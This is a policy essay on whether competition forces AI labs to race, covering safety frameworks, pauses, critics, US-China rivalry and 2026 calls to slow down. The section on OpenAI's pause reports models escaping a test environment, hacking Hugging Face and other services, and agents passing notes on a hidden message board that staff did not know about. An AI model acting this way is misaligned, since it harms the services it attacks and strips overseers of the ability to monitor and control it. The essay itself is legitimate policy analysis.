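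OpenAI's new framework also requires testing for fewer risks. It no longer covers persuasion, which includes manipulating people's political views, although OpenAI still studies the subject. OpenAI's stated reason, which did not involve rivals, was that persuasion is a problem for society as a whole to solve and falls outside its definition of severe harm. Critics may think this was a poor decision, but a company with no competitors could have made it too.

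### Companies that waited

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Safeguards in the public version passed some requests to a weaker model.

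This was roughly what Harris and Raskin had asked for in 2023, a slower public release while research continued. Anthropic did it voluntarily while competing with other companies, which counts against any strong version of the claim that a single company can't hold back.

Anthropic's wait is weaker evidence against the view that rivalry reduces safety. A lab with a comfortable lead can wait without being overtaken, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The wait also lasted only about two months, and the sequence of events fits two explanations for why it ended. Anthropic may have ended it because the safeguards were ready, in which case competition had little to do with the timing, or because rivals were catching up, in which case competition limited how long it could wait.

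OpenAI slowed down that summer in more difficult circumstances. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI models had escaped from a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

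Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. The company reported delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. But it continued working on products for customers and doing some of the training.

The pause suggests that written commitments can have some effect even in a race, because the framework required OpenAI to stop at the Critical level until it had worked out suitable safeguards. That makes Anthropic's decision to give up its own promise look more important. But the pause followed an accident that exposed a serious gap in monitoring. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous. Haste could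 explain that choice, but so could a failure to imagine what the agents would do, and OpenAI has published nothing about the pause that favors either explanation.

### How much room do companies have?

Anthropic's experience suggests that competition does not always stop a company from adopting safeguards its rivals lack. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections for some of its models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this without waiting for its competitors, and later described the cost to the company as reasonable.

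Anthropic warned that the same might not be true of the stricter protections that more capable models would need. How cautious a company can be under competition probably depends on how much each precaution hurts its business. A filter can run alongside a product that is already on sale, whereas a long pause delays the next one, so competition is likely to discourage long pauses much more than filters. OpenAI could spare two weeks in August, but that is poor evidence that it could spare six months.

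The example doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because Anthropic had rivals throughout. It might have added the filters sooner, or tested them for longer, if nobody had been close behind. Anthropic was also judging its own costs. But rivalry is a weak excuse for a company to leave out the cheaper safeguards when a direct competitor has adopted the same protection and is still competing.

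## What are the main objections to the framing, and how are they answered?

Harris's critics mostly object to how he describes the competition between AI companies, or to the idea of slowing it down. Few deny that the companies compete.

### "Criti-hype" and present harms

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. Such a critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform the world, and objects only that the transformation will be terrible. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the term to the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

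Vinsel made a similar complaint in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, a 2023 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review. Vinsel wrote that boosters such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and critics such as the letter's organisers were "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". Vinsel told managers there was no evidence that their companies would fall behind if they paused to think before adopting AI, because the advantage from a digital technology tends to disappear once everybody has it.

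This advice was for companies that buy AI, not those that build it, but it also raises a problem for Harris. If the labs overestimate what they will gain by being first, repeating that the winner takes everything gives them another reason to hurry.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, attacked Harris and Raskin's talk in an April 2023 Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Weiss-Blatt accused them of treating AI as a monster with godlike power over people, as *The Social Dilemma* had treated algorithms, and of distracting the public from deepfakes, bias, weak cybersecurity and a lack of accountability.

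Weiss-Blatt also traced the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction to a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted people who had attended two machine learning conferences. Only 17% responded. Of the 738 respondents, 162 answered the question about humans failing to control AI, and 81 of those gave a probability of 10% or more. The question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so it also covered outcomes in which humanity survives with little power.

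"Half of AI researchers" meant 81 of the 162 people who answered the question. The low response rate is a more serious problem than the small sample, because people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. A random sample of 162 would usually give the right share to within about eight percentage points. Harris and Raskin also left out that the question included disempowerment, which made the result sound deadlier than what was asked.

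The complaint about present harms is harder to apply to the original talk, whose most memorable example was a chatbot that children were already using. The talk's argument about haste doesn't depend on AI being powerful, since a company can be just as reckless with an unintelligent product. UMBAU's essay even reports that many researchers think software sold as AI is often "dangerous when used in mainstream products, before it’s ready", which is very close to what Harris said on NBC.

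The objection has more force against Harris's later warnings about machines that escape control. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others responded to the pause letter by saying the real problems were concentrated power, discrimination and wasted energy. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since argued in a KQED interview that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. A campaign for laws against rogue AI does compete with other campaigns for politicians' time.

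But an alarming claim can suit a company's marketing and still be true. UMBAU's essay dismissed the idea that ChatGPT was a step towards general intelligence and called it "a text generator". That judgement has aged badly, and after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the danger was no longer just a story that helped sell the product. Blix and Glimmer share many of the critics' worries about big technology companies, but in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they too think that calling everything hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what AI is doing to jobs and politics.

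### Whether calling it a race helps to start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of an AI race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may skip precautions to keep up. The rival sees this and starts racing too, which makes the belief true.

The earlier payoff example shows how this could happen. Suppose a disaster would reduce each lab's payoff by 500 instead of 100. A lab then does best by testing fully if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to do the same. If everyone tells each lab that the other is racing, both will rush, although each would much prefer that they both tested.

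Harris is aware of this danger. Introducing an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in December 2025, he told the story of the "missile gap". A 1957 American government report warned that the Soviet Union had built up a huge nuclear arsenal. According to Harris, the report said the Soviets had hundreds of intercontinental missiles when they had four. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and then expanded America's own arsenal.

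Katja Grace, who led the survey that Harris and Raskin quoted, goes further and doubts that speed is in the racers' own interest. In a 2023 essay for Time, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. The side that gets ahead in an arms race can at least win, but Grace warned that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

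The obvious reply is that the companies are plainly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, agrees, but argues that this doesn't make going fast good for them, since people can compete fiercely for a prize they would be better off without.

Harris says that a company that doesn't deploy will lose. He accepts that moving fast benefits each company, and he asks for rules to change that. Grace disagrees, and thinks a company that understood the danger might slow down without any rules. Who is right depends on how likely a disaster is and how much one company's caution reduces that risk, since caution doesn't help if the other companies would cause the disaster anyway.

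Harris's best defence is that he uses "recklessness" to warn people where the race leads, and that it would be very hard to negotiate an end to a race nobody was allowed to mention. This defence is strong for companies, which were already competing over chatbots before Harris described the race. It is weaker for the United States and China, because it isn't clear that they want the same thing.

### Are the United States and China in the same race?

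Harris put this question to two China specialists on the Center's December podcast, the technology analyst Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Xu said China's main national strategy, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI. It tells officials to put AI into manufacturing, science, public services and so on. "They aren't trying to build AGI," Xu said of most Chinese developers. "They're trying to make a profit."

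Sheehan inferred the government's priorities from how it spends scarce resources. American export controls, which began in 2022 and have tightened since, leave China short of the advanced chips needed for the largest models. A government planning a secret crash programme to build AGI would want to save its chips, but Beijing was encouraging local officials across the country to use them for health care and factories. Money was also scarce. Venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021, according to Sheehan, and a property crash had drained local government budgets.

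Harris pressed them on the other possibility, pointing out that China had begun tracking the passports of employees at DeepSeek, its best-known AI company. Sheehan wouldn't rule out a hidden project "somewhere deep in a bunker in Western China" and agreed that DeepSeek's founder believes in AGI.

Their evidence is good on what Beijing was telling its officials but much weaker on what it might be hiding. It also describes the end of 2025, and a government that treats AI as a tool for growth could change its mind if it saw America gaining a military advantage from more general systems. Werner (2024) warned of this in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, arguing that an us-versus-them account of AI wins support in Washington but also gives China a reason to join the race. Harris made a similar point about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who by Harris's account had said not to worry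 about DeepSeek because American companies had more computing power and would use AI to improve AI. Harris thought that saying so in public invited China to take the same risk.

Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, also finds the comparison too simple. Hass points out that private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's, and says that the idea of a single race obscures their different goals. The two countries do compete over chips, markets and military power. But the claim that China will build AGI first unless America hurries requires evidence that China is trying to, and in December 2025 there was little.

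### Whether the framing lets executives off

If every company must race or lose, it's hard to blame the people in charge. Sonja Amadae, a University of Helsinki political scientist who wrote *Prisoners of Reason*, challenged that logic in *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology podcast conversation with Harris and Raskin.

Amadae argues that game theory is an invention that people treat as a law of nature. The mathematician John von Neumann developed it in the 1940s, partly to work out how to win parlour games such as poker, and strategists then applied it to nuclear weapons. In Amadae's view, game theory assumes that everything valuable is scarce, that people are strategic competitors by nature, and that anyone who refuses to compete will lose. A person who learns to think this way expects betrayal and so betrays first. Amadae said that students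 in Finland, where people trust each other a great deal, "just cooperate" when they meet the prisoner's dilemma, and often couldn't follow the reasoning for doing anything else.

According to the transcript in StationLM's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), the way out starts with asking each side whether it would cooperate if the other already had. In the payoff example, a lab whose rival is sure to test still earns more by rushing, so a lab that cares only about those payoffs would answer no. An executive who answers yes cares about something else, such as keeping a promise or not endangering the public. If both executives answer yes and believe each other, they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

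Amadae is right that executives help decide what counts as winning. But the argument is a bit unfair to game theory, which can include any value a player holds and includes extensive work on when cooperation lasts. Classroom games also differ greatly from a market in which investors can replace a chief executive who keeps losing. Harris said in the same conversation that competitive systems favour people who lack empathy. That might explain why the remaining executives are willing to race, but it doesn't excuse them.

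Fear of a shared disaster might lead rivals to cooperate even when they don't trust each other. Amadae pointed to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan later said it had influenced his thinking. Raskin argued that once both sides saw nuclear war as an infinite loss, cooperation became the rational choice, and that a clear enough picture of where AI is heading could have the same effect. This argument is still game theory, with a worse payoff for disaster. It also fails in Tan's case, where a company expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway.

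### The calls to slow down in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test whether executives are really trapped. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request for the means to slow down together fits Harris's view that one company can't do it alone.

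In September Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. The heads of three competing labs, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Amodei turned this into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A lab that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

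By early December these were still proposals, and September's White House accord set no limit on speed. Anthropic kept releasing models while it waited for a law, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November.

Harris could fairly cite this as support. Four rivals said they wanted to go slower, but their agreement alone didn't produce a slowdown. Each would have to trust the others, and any lab that hadn't joined, to slow down too, and competitors who agree to hold back products may face antitrust problems. Those are decent reasons to want legislation.

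They don't explain why none of the four made a more modest promise. A company could publish the terms on which it would wait 60 days, name the competitors that would have to do the same, and invite an outside body to check compliance. It would risk almost nothing, because the promise would take effect only if the others joined. Backing a slowdown in general terms is even easier and brings good publicity. The pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year also showed that a lab can stop some of its work for weeks without collapsing.

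It is reasonable to claim that no company can stop alone for a year, but that claim is a much less convincing excuse for doing nothing this month. Executives also choose what to lobby for. A chief executive who is truly trapped by competition should be working hard for a rule that would free every company from the race, and the public can use Harris's framing to judge whether that is happening.

### Is slowing down the greater danger?

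Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, argued for staying ahead in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. Buchanan expected very capable AI to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and thought the United States had to lead to influence how the world used it. He borrowed the point from a speech about space in which Kennedy said that technology has no conscience of its own and that America could help decide between peace and war only from a position of strength. On this view, if open societies slow down, an authoritarian government may set the terms for AI's use instead.

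Buchanan didn't think leading required carelessness. His example was the American railways, where signals and better brakes reduced crashes and so made people more willing to travel by train. Harris could accept nearly all of that, but they differ over what to do when a safety measure causes delay.

Weiss-Blatt makes a blunter version of the argument in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Techdirt, 2026), a review of a documentary featuring Harris. Weiss-Blatt concludes that while Western film-makers promote people who want to stop AI, the Chinese Communist Party "is racing ahead", and calls this the real strategic threat. This is odd coming from a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and the review contains no evidence for it.

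Harris has long answered that reckless deployment weakens the country that does it. On the podcast with Xu and Sheehan, he compared the two countries to athletes taking steroids. He said AI builds economic and military power as steroids build muscle, but also causes screen addiction and mass unemployment, which he likened to organ failure. He suggested that narrower systems, built for particular tasks, would have fewer of these side effects.

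The comparison is a good answer to anyone who measures national strength only by the power of a country's models, but it doesn't fully answer Buchanan. Organ failure takes years, and a country could lose a war or a decisive lead in cyberattacks before its rival got ill. Harris concedes part of this in the same episode, saying that countries that build AI outcompete those that don't. The remaining dispute is about how long a country can safely delay. A 90-day wait uses up most of a four-month lead but hardly matters to a country two years ahead.

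What gets delayed also matters. If Xu and Sheehan are right that China is concentrating on putting AI to use, the slower public rollout Harris requested in 2023 would hold America back in the area where China is trying hardest. Delaying the next generation of frontier models would set America back less against such a rival. Harris's newer worry about the race to AGI is therefore easier to reconcile with competing against China than his original one.

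Sheehan proposed "safety in parallel", a way for the two countries to become safer without trusting each other. Each would regulate AI for its own reasons and share methods that the other could copy, much as American and Soviet scientists once discussed locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A binding treaty might follow later, though Sheehan thought one unrealistic for now. Safety in parallel would help with safeguards that a country wants anyway, but it wouldn't do much to bring about a long pause, which each side would accept only if it could see the other pausing too.

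David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different objection to Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture". This means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost a rich lab relatively little, so they could keep newcomers out if the law applied to smaller companies. But the 60 to 90 day wait would delay whoever had just built a much stronger model, often a leading lab such as Anthropic, and give its competitors time to catch up.

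A company can also benefit from a rule that protects the public, as both labs do in the payoff example when the law forbids them to rush. Sacks's suspicion is a good reason to let people outside the industry write the details of such rules, including which companies they cover and who does the testing, but it isn't evidence that the labs are safe at their present speed.
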